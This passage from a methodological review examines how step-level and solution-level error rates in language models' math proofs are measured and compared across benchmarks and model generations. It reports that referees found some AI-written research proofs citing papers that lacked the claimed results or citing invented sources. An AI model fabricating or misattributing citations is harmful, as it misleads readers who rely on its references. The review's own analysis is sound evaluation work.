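| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 has far more successful solutions but a smaller share of correct steps. The explanation lies in how OpenAI collected the labels.

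In phase 1, each solution continued from a good alternative, or from a step the labeller wrote if all the alternatives were bad. Most solutions therefore ended correctly, but the bad alternatives still counted as wrong steps. Suppose a solution has eight steps with five alternatives each, and two of every five are wrong. Then 24 of the 40 labelled steps (60%) are correct, even though the finished solution has no errors.

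In phase 2, labellers stopped at the first negative step. A solution that first goes wrong at step 4 therefore contributes three correct steps and one wrong one, so 75% of its labelled steps are correct even though the solution fails. Any wrong steps after the fourth are not counted.

OpenAI also chose the phase 2 solutions for their wrong answers. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote many solutions per problem. The researchers' current PRM ranked them, and labellers saw the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Labellers saw only a few correct solutions, which the researchers had added deliberately or the automatic grading had marked wrong. The selection probably raised the share of correct steps too, since a wrong solution that a PRM scores highly is likely to go wrong late or subtly.

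This kind of selection is useful for training. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong answers made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. But the 13.2% does not measure how often the model solves MATH problems, and the 74.1% is not its usual share of correct steps. Estimating either rate would require a random sample of the model's solutions.

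The combined column shows how many labels the alternatives add. Its percentages match a weighted average of the two phases only if phase 1 contains about 1.4% of the solutions. Phase 1 contains about 5% of the labels, so it has roughly 38 labels per solution, compared with 10 in phase 2.

Phase 2 solutions have about ten labels each, and 25.9% of those labels are not "correct", which is about 2.7 per solution. But a solution that stops at its first error can have only one wrong step of its own. The table must therefore also include rejected alternatives, count neutral steps as incorrect, or both. In the greatest-common-factor solution, counting the four alternatives to step 3 makes two of seven labels (29%) negative instead of one of three.

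*SHARP* picked one of four solutions to each problem so that the step error rate across the whole dataset would approach a target. For MATH problems the target was 10%, and the published data match it almost exactly, so this figure reflects the selection rather than how often the models make errors. In the training portion, 53.7% of the MATH solutions contain an error.

### Errors in solutions with right answers

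The way solutions are selected also affects the best-known figures on flawed solutions with right answers. *ProcessBench* took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and annotators then looked for errors in both groups.

| Problems | Right answers checked | With an error | Share | Models that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | twelve, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
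| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | ten, 1.5 to 72 billion |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | eight, 7 to 72 billion |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | eight, 7 to 72 billion |

All of these are Llama and Qwen models from 2024, far behind the best models of 2026. The rows also differ slightly in which models they cover. Zheng and colleagues left the weakest models out of the two Olympiad-level sets, and a software bug kept two of the largest out of the MATH set. These differences probably don't explain the trend, because the share rose with difficulty for every model. The GSM8K figure is based on only seven solutions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%. Discarding solutions on which annotators couldn't agree may have lowered all four shares.

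These shares are not solution error rates, because they leave out wrong answers. If *A* is the share of right answers and *f* is the share of those with an error, then

solution error rate = (1 − *A*) + *A* × *f*,

assuming that every solution with a wrong answer contains a wrong step. A model that gets 90% of MATH problems right, with *f* at 18.8%, would have errors in about 27% of its solutions. In the MATH part of *ProcessBench* itself, 59.4% of solutions have an error, but only because half of them had wrong answers by design.

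The newest comparable figure comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who used much newer models. Of their 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) were flawed. Adding the 83 solutions with wrong answers gives a solution error rate of 107/237, or 45%.

The 15.6% is lower than the Olympiad-level shares in *ProcessBench*, but this isn't clear evidence of progress. Yeadon and colleagues' questions are in physics, and their rules are more lenient. They don't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, whereas *ProcessBench* sometimes does. Counting only the two solutions without a valid argument for their answer would give 1.3%.

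The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 11% to 22%. The labels were also hard to determine. Human physicists and a pair of debating models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

Whether an answer counts as right depends on the answer key, which can itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the reference answer for 14 of their 79 questions. With the original key, a correct answer to one of these questions could have counted as wrong, and a wrong answer that matched the key could have counted as right.

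Mang and colleagues report that somewhat older models reached a higher share of their right answers through unsound reasoning. The share was 8 of 27 (30%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 26 (42%) for Claude Sonnet 4. But the researchers chose the questions to provoke this failure, so these shares aren't estimates of how common it is in general.

Their experiment with repeated attempts shows another way the denominator matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. Because these are percentages of problems rather than of solutions, one lucky attempt in a thousand is enough to count a problem as solved. The gap can therefore be wide even if unsound solutions are a small share of all the model's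 solutions.

### What to publish with an error rate

Some published scores can't be converted into an error rate. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, start with the share of correct steps on a scale of 0 to 10, then subtract points if the solution's length differs from a reference or if its first error comes early. Their combined score also gives 30% of the weight to the final answer. The fourteen models they tested averaged 4.36, but this doesn't mean 56% of the steps were wrong.

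Anyone who publishes a rate from step labels should state the following:

- The numerator and denominator as counts, and whether the rate pools all steps or averages over solutions.
- Where labelling stopped, and what label any later steps received.
- Whether inherited errors, neutral steps, redundant steps and missing justifications count as wrong, and whether rejected alternatives count as steps.
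- How the solutions were cut, and the average number of steps in each, since finer steps lower the rate.
- Which models wrote the solutions, and when, and how difficult the problems were.
- How the researchers chose the solutions, including any balancing of right and wrong answers, and how many they discarded.
- The share of right answers in the sample, and whether anyone checked the answer key.
- Who or what assigned the labels, and how often independent annotators agreed.
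- A confidence interval that allows for related steps and solutions.

The margin of error depends heavily on whether errors in the same problem tend to occur together. Treating the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* as independent gives a margin of about 2 points around the 42%. But the steps come from solutions to only 80 problems, and one early mistake can make many later steps wrong. If all the steps for a problem were right or wrong together, the margin would be about 11 points. The true margin lies between the two. Yeadon and colleagues handle this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole questions, keeping all three solutions to each together, and recalculating their results each time.

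## Comparing error types across generations of models

A common view is that logical gaps and unsupported claims have replaced calculation errors in language models' solutions. Testing this requires counts of errors by type for older and newer models. Researchers have published such counts since 2022, but studies of different models have usually also used different problems, lists of error types and graders.

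### Short answers, 2022 to 2023

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes an early count of error types. In this 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that worked examples in a prompt lead a model to write out its own working. The researchers also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, answered a grade-school problem wrongly. Four (8%) had only arithmetic errors that a calculator would have fixed. Eight (16%) were correct except for using the wrong numbers, which the researchers called a symbol mapping error. Eleven (22%) were missing one step, and the other 27 (54%) showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent.

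The 8% is a minimum for calculation errors. A solution that misread the question and also multiplied badly would count as a misunderstanding.

Later in 2022, another Google team published error counts for Minerva, a family of models trained on mathematical text. They looked at 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved and the 8-billion-parameter version didn't. The smaller model's failures included 82 cases of incorrect reasoning, 70 of incorrect calculation, 22 misread questions and 16 false facts. The remaining 11 were solutions that stopped too soon, invented mathematical objects or had some other fault.

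In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft inspected GPT-4's wrong answers to MATH problems and attributed most of them to arithmetic and calculation mistakes, whereas the older ChatGPT often produced arguments too incoherent for better arithmetic to fix.

The early record conflicts with the common claim. Calculation errors made up 8% of LaMDA's failures, 35% of the small Minerva model's, and most of GPT-4's. Part of the rise comes from differences in the problems, since MATH requires heavier algebra than grade-school arithmetic does. But a rise also makes sense for a single model family on fixed problems, because a model has to interpret a question correctly and choose a workable method before a calculation error can be the only thing wrong with its solution.

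### Share and rate

The chain-of-thought paper also gives a small example of how percentages can mislead. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, then checked which of those problems the 540-billion-parameter version got right.

| Fault | Smaller PaLM | Fixed by the larger PaLM | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 20 (44%) | 6 | 14 (61%) |
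| One step missing | 18 (40%) | 12 | 6 (26%) |
| Other | 7 (16%) | 4 | 3 (13%) |

Misunderstandings rose from 44% to 61% of the failures, although there were six fewer of them. (The last column assumes that the larger model failed in the same way as the smaller one on the problems it didn't fix.)

Logical errors can become less frequent while making up a larger share of all errors. Suppose an old model makes 40 calculation errors and 40 logical errors per 100 solutions, and a new one makes 5 and 15. Logical errors have fallen by more than half, but their share of the total has risen from 50% to 75%. The percentages alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the new model reasons worse.

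In general, if the old and new models each write the same number of solutions,

new share / old share = (fraction of that type remaining) / (fraction of all errors remaining).

In this example, 15 of the 40 logical errors and 20 of the 80 total errors remain, so the logical share grows by a factor of 0.375/0.25 = 1.5. An error type's share rises whenever its count falls by a smaller proportion than the total. The common claim could therefore mean either that logical errors make up a larger part of the remaining errors or that models now make more of them. Only a rate can support the second meaning.

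### Olympiad proofs in 2025

By 2025, graders had moved on to full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov and colleagues, tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. The paper's first version covered nearly 150 solutions. The graders sorted failures into flawed logic, unproven assumptions, lack of a workable idea, and algebra or arithmetic mistakes. Flawed logic was the most common. The models generally handled algebra and arithmetic well, but DeepSeek-R1 made noticeably more mistakes there than the others.

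That exception is hard to reconcile with DeltaBench, the set of long reasoning traces described earlier, where calculation errors were only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes and 17.9% of QwQ's. The two models came out within a few months of each other. If the share of calculation errors can differ almost sixfold between models of the same age, and can be low for one model in one dataset but high in another, a difference between single models from 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence of a difference between generations.

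The two largest expert gradings of that year don't help much with error types, because judges for the Open Proof Corpus marked whole proofs only as correct or incorrect, and *Hard2Verify* marks steps the same way. *Hard2Verify* does show that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in similar places, usually after a few correct steps. When the three models graded one another's solutions, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions.

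This suggests that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which may be part of what people mean when they say that logical gaps have become the main type of error. But a wrong sign in the middle of a long formula can also be subtle, so subtlety isn't evidence of the type of error.

### Two models on the same problems

The best comparison so far is in *AdvancedMathBench*. Kong and colleagues had models write proofs for 245 university-level problems, 200 undergraduate and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams or similar sources. They sorted every failed proof from GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting and from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker open model, into one of ten error types or "other".

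| Main fault | Intern-S2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to prove the wrong thing | 36 (20.3%) | 27 (28.7%) |
| Misreads the problem | 12 (6.8%) | 14 (14.9%) |
| Unjustified assumption | 16 (9.0%) | 10 (10.6%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 (0.6%) | 2 (2.1%) |
| Unjustified leap | 41 (23.2%) | 13 (13.8%) |
| Circular reasoning | 11 (6.2%) | 4 (4.3%) |
| False mathematical fact | 18 (10.2%) | 8 (8.5%) |
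| Calculation error | 11 (6.2%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete argument | 10 (5.6%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 8 (4.5%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Other | 13 (7.3%) | 13 (13.8%) |
| All failures | 177 | 94 |

These data support the first half of the common claim. The totals are consistent with one proof per problem for each model. If so, Intern-S2 made 4.5 calculation errors per 100 proofs and GPT-5.5 made 0.4. If both models were equally likely to make calculation errors, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

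"Logical gaps and unsupported claims" made up a smaller share of failures for GPT-5.5 than for Intern-S2. Unjustified leaps fell from 41 to 13, and their share fell too. Intern-S2 had 67 failures (38%) and GPT-5.5 had 24 (26%) when the category is given its widest reasonable meaning by adding unjustified assumptions and incomplete arguments. The share of failures at the very start, where a model sets out to disprove a true statement or solves a different problem from the one it was given, rose from 27% to 44%, although their number fell from 48 to 41.

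Intern-S2's proofs had about four unjustified leaps for every calculation error, and GPT-5.5's had thirteen. This is weak evidence that leaps have become more common relative to calculation errors, because GPT-5.5 made only one calculation error. If it had made three, the ratio would be about the same for both models.

Three things limit this comparison. Both models date from 2026, so they differ in strength rather than generation. An automatic verifier decided which proofs had failed, and Kong and colleagues don't say who assigned the error types. The verifier is also a trained version of Intern-S2, the weaker prover, so it may overlook some of the same errors that Intern-S2 does.

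The untrained Intern-S2 accepted 251 invalid proofs among the 888 expert-labelled ones described earlier, and in 32 of these the fault it missed was a calculation error. GPT-5.5 missed 15 such errors. Training made the verifier much stricter, but if it still misses some slips, the true slip counts are higher than 11 and 1.

### Other gradings from 2026

Competition proofs show a similar pattern. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, gives the main reason each of 2,945 proofs lost credit.

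| Main reason for losing credit | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The central idea is missing | 1,213 | 41.2% |
| Aims at the wrong mathematical claim | 588 | 20.0% |
| Formatting fault, or no score | 324 | 11.0% |
| A lemma is false | 290 | 9.8% |
| The induction breaks down | 202 | 6.9% |
| A leap has no justification | 144 | 4.9% |
| Some cases are missing | 114 | 3.9% |
| Any other mathematical fault | 70 | 2.4% |

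GPT-5.5 lost credit on 174 of its 400 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 203 and Kimi K2.6 on 245. The stronger models still failed mainly for the first two reasons. The table has no separate row for calculation errors. If the graders recorded them separately, they must be among the 70 in the last row, which merges the rare categories. But a proof with no central idea gets that label even if it also contains calculation errors, so the table doesn't show how many proofs contain them.

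The strongest evidence that models now fail through unsupported claims comes from research-level proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. One system was GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, and the others were academic programs that call public models many times. At least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it.

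The referees repeatedly found routine parts worked out in great detail while the hardest steps had little or no argument. Some solutions relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that didn't contain it. In one solution to a probability problem, the whole proof depended on a lemma that the system presented as a consequence of published work. The cited sources don't seem to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. They also flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. In at least 12, a citation was wrong, invented or didn't support the claim.

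In a different kind of failure, one system tried to prove that the answer to a computability problem was negative when it was positive. Trying to prove the wrong answer is the most common fault in GPT-5.5's failed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*.

The referees wrote reports and gave verdicts but didn't count errors by type. The verdicts also tend to hide slips, because a solution with an error could still pass as needing only minor revisions. The test was whether a specialist could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Most isolated sign errors would meet that test, but a missing argument for the main step would not.

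The third batch, from October 2026, has the same limitation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that its five systems passed nine, seven, four, three and none of ten new problems, where a passing solution could contain minor, easily corrected errors. The organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring since June, so the two batches don't show a trend even in success rates.

Two smaller pieces of evidence agree with the referees' remarks, but neither could have contradicted them. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* audited eight proofs and attributed the failure of all eight to an unjustified claim. Its only other categories were invented citations, changing the problem without saying so, and wrongly extending a local result to a global one, so it had no category for calculation errors.

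*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) examined 4,842 traces in which a model could already give the right answer and then lost it by reasoning further. Most of the models were small and worked with images. Logical and visual errors dominated, and calculation errors were a small fraction. But a model that has already reached the right answer has probably done the necessary arithmetic, so this sample leaves out many of the solutions in which a calculation error would have caused a wrong answer.

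### Slips that remain

Calculation errors have become rarer in the strongest models but still occur. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Those three are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only errors that were found within a day and were serious enough for a withdrawal.

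Slips are also easier to find where they do no harm. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 flawed physics solutions with correct answers from GPT-5.5 and two models of similar strength, and seven of these (29%) had a harmless numerical or algebraic slip. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a calculation error was the main fault in only 1.1% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs. The first figure covers harmless errors in successful answers and the second covers the main reason a proof failed, so either one cited alone could mislead readers about how common calculation errors still are.

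Human mathematicians make such slips too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a collection of 100 research papers whose authors later corrected an error. In one of its three printed examples, a reader found a mistake in a lemma's calculations, but the main results still held after the correction.

### What else changed along with the models

**The problems got harder, and their subjects changed.** Experts who graded proofs by five frontier models for *QEDBENCH* found the models reliable in calculation-heavy fields such as differential equations, and much weaker in combinatorics and graph theory. Error types should therefore depend on the mix of subjects. In *AdvancedMathBench*, graph theory makes up 1.5% of the undergraduate problems and 31% of the doctoral ones, so a comparison of the two levels reflects differences in subject as well as difficulty.

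Some of the apparent growth in logical gaps comes from the switch from short-answer problems to proofs, where graders look for more of these gaps. The 2022 analyses of failures only examined solutions with wrong final answers, so they left out any solution that guessed a pattern from three cases and got the right number. In a proof, graders count that guess as an error.

The instructions given to the solver can also affect which errors a grader finds. Kong and colleagues told models not to skip any computation and warned that using advanced results would earn no marks. Writing out every computation shows more arithmetic in which a grader could find a slip, while a model that skips some may lose marks for a gap.

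**Tools and computing budgets differ.** Wei and colleagues also reported results with an external calculator, which removes arithmetic slips without changing the model. *Hard2Verify* allowed no tools. In First Proof's second batch, GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost $117 for the ten problems, while a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that called the same model repeatedly cost $4,799. Model generation could not explain any differences between these two systems' errors.

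Kong and colleagues count a wrong formula, inequality or quantitative result as a false mathematical fact, not a calculation error. Many of these would be calculation errors under the order of questions suggested earlier. Merging the two types raises GPT-5.5's calculation errors from 1 to 9 (9.6% of its failures) and Intern-S2's from 11 to 29 (16.4%). GPT-5.5, the stronger model, still makes fewer, but Intern-S2's count is now about three times as high instead of eleven times.

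At the other extreme, a broad category like "logical gap" in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* would probably be the most common error type for almost any model.

Graders have become stricter. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a checker that must write out a detailed justification for every step before accepting it. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all ten invalid ones, including two that a model reading each proof as a whole had accepted. But it failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones. One of these didn't state that a certain group consists of matrices, which specialists take for granted, and without that assumption the checker couldn't complete a step.

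A count based on its rejections would include three logical gaps that specialists wouldn't consider errors. Strictness inflates this category more than the others because the amount of explanation a step needs is partly a matter of judgement, while the correctness of a sum is not.

Most of these changes raise the measured share of logical errors. Harder problems, a demand for proofs, broad categories and strict graders all make logical errors look more common, and calculators make slips rarer. The share could therefore have risen between 2022 and 2026 even if models had improved equally at reasoning and calculation.

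### A study that would settle it

The study would give the same problems to models from each year since 2022, with the same prompt, no tools and the same length limit. Older models with downloadable weights are the practical choice, since companies withdraw their older hosted models. The problems should range from easy to hard, because older models will fail research-level problems before they calculate anything, and newer ones will hardly ever fail grade-school problems.

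Graders would read every solution, including those with right answers, and record every error instead of one main reason per failure. They would assign each error a type from a single list and note whether it invalidates the solution. Two graders would label each solution independently.

Graders also shouldn't know which model wrote each solution. First Proof's animal names help hide this, but a grader who has read a few dozen solutions may recognise a model by its layout. Putting all solutions into one format would help, provided a program checks that the wording hasn't changed.

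Planted errors would show how much the graders miss. Suppose they catch 90% of planted slips and 60% of planted gaps. If they then find 9 slips and 12 gaps in a model's own work, the best estimates of the true counts are 10 slips and 20 gaps. The accuracy of this correction depends on how realistic the planted errors are.

The results should give errors of each type per 100 solutions, slips per 100 calculations, and unjustified claims per 100 inferences. The last two rates matter because solutions differ in length. A model that abandons a problem after two lines has few opportunities to make a slip. A model that writes ten pages of algebra could make more slips per solution than its predecessor even if it calculates more reliably.

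Such a study would take about 700 hours of expert time per model, not counting any second opinions. It would need about 280 solutions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 1% in the share of solutions that contain a slip, and labelling and review took two and a half hours per solution in *Hard2Verify*.

An easier first step would be to classify errors that experts have already described. The 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* come with experts' comments, and the dataset built from First Proof's second batch describes 24 errors in 13 flawed solutions. Applying one list of error types to both would show how much the choice of categories alone affects the comparison. It wouldn't give error rates, because researchers chose proofs that were hard to judge for the first set and solutions that referees agreed on for the second.
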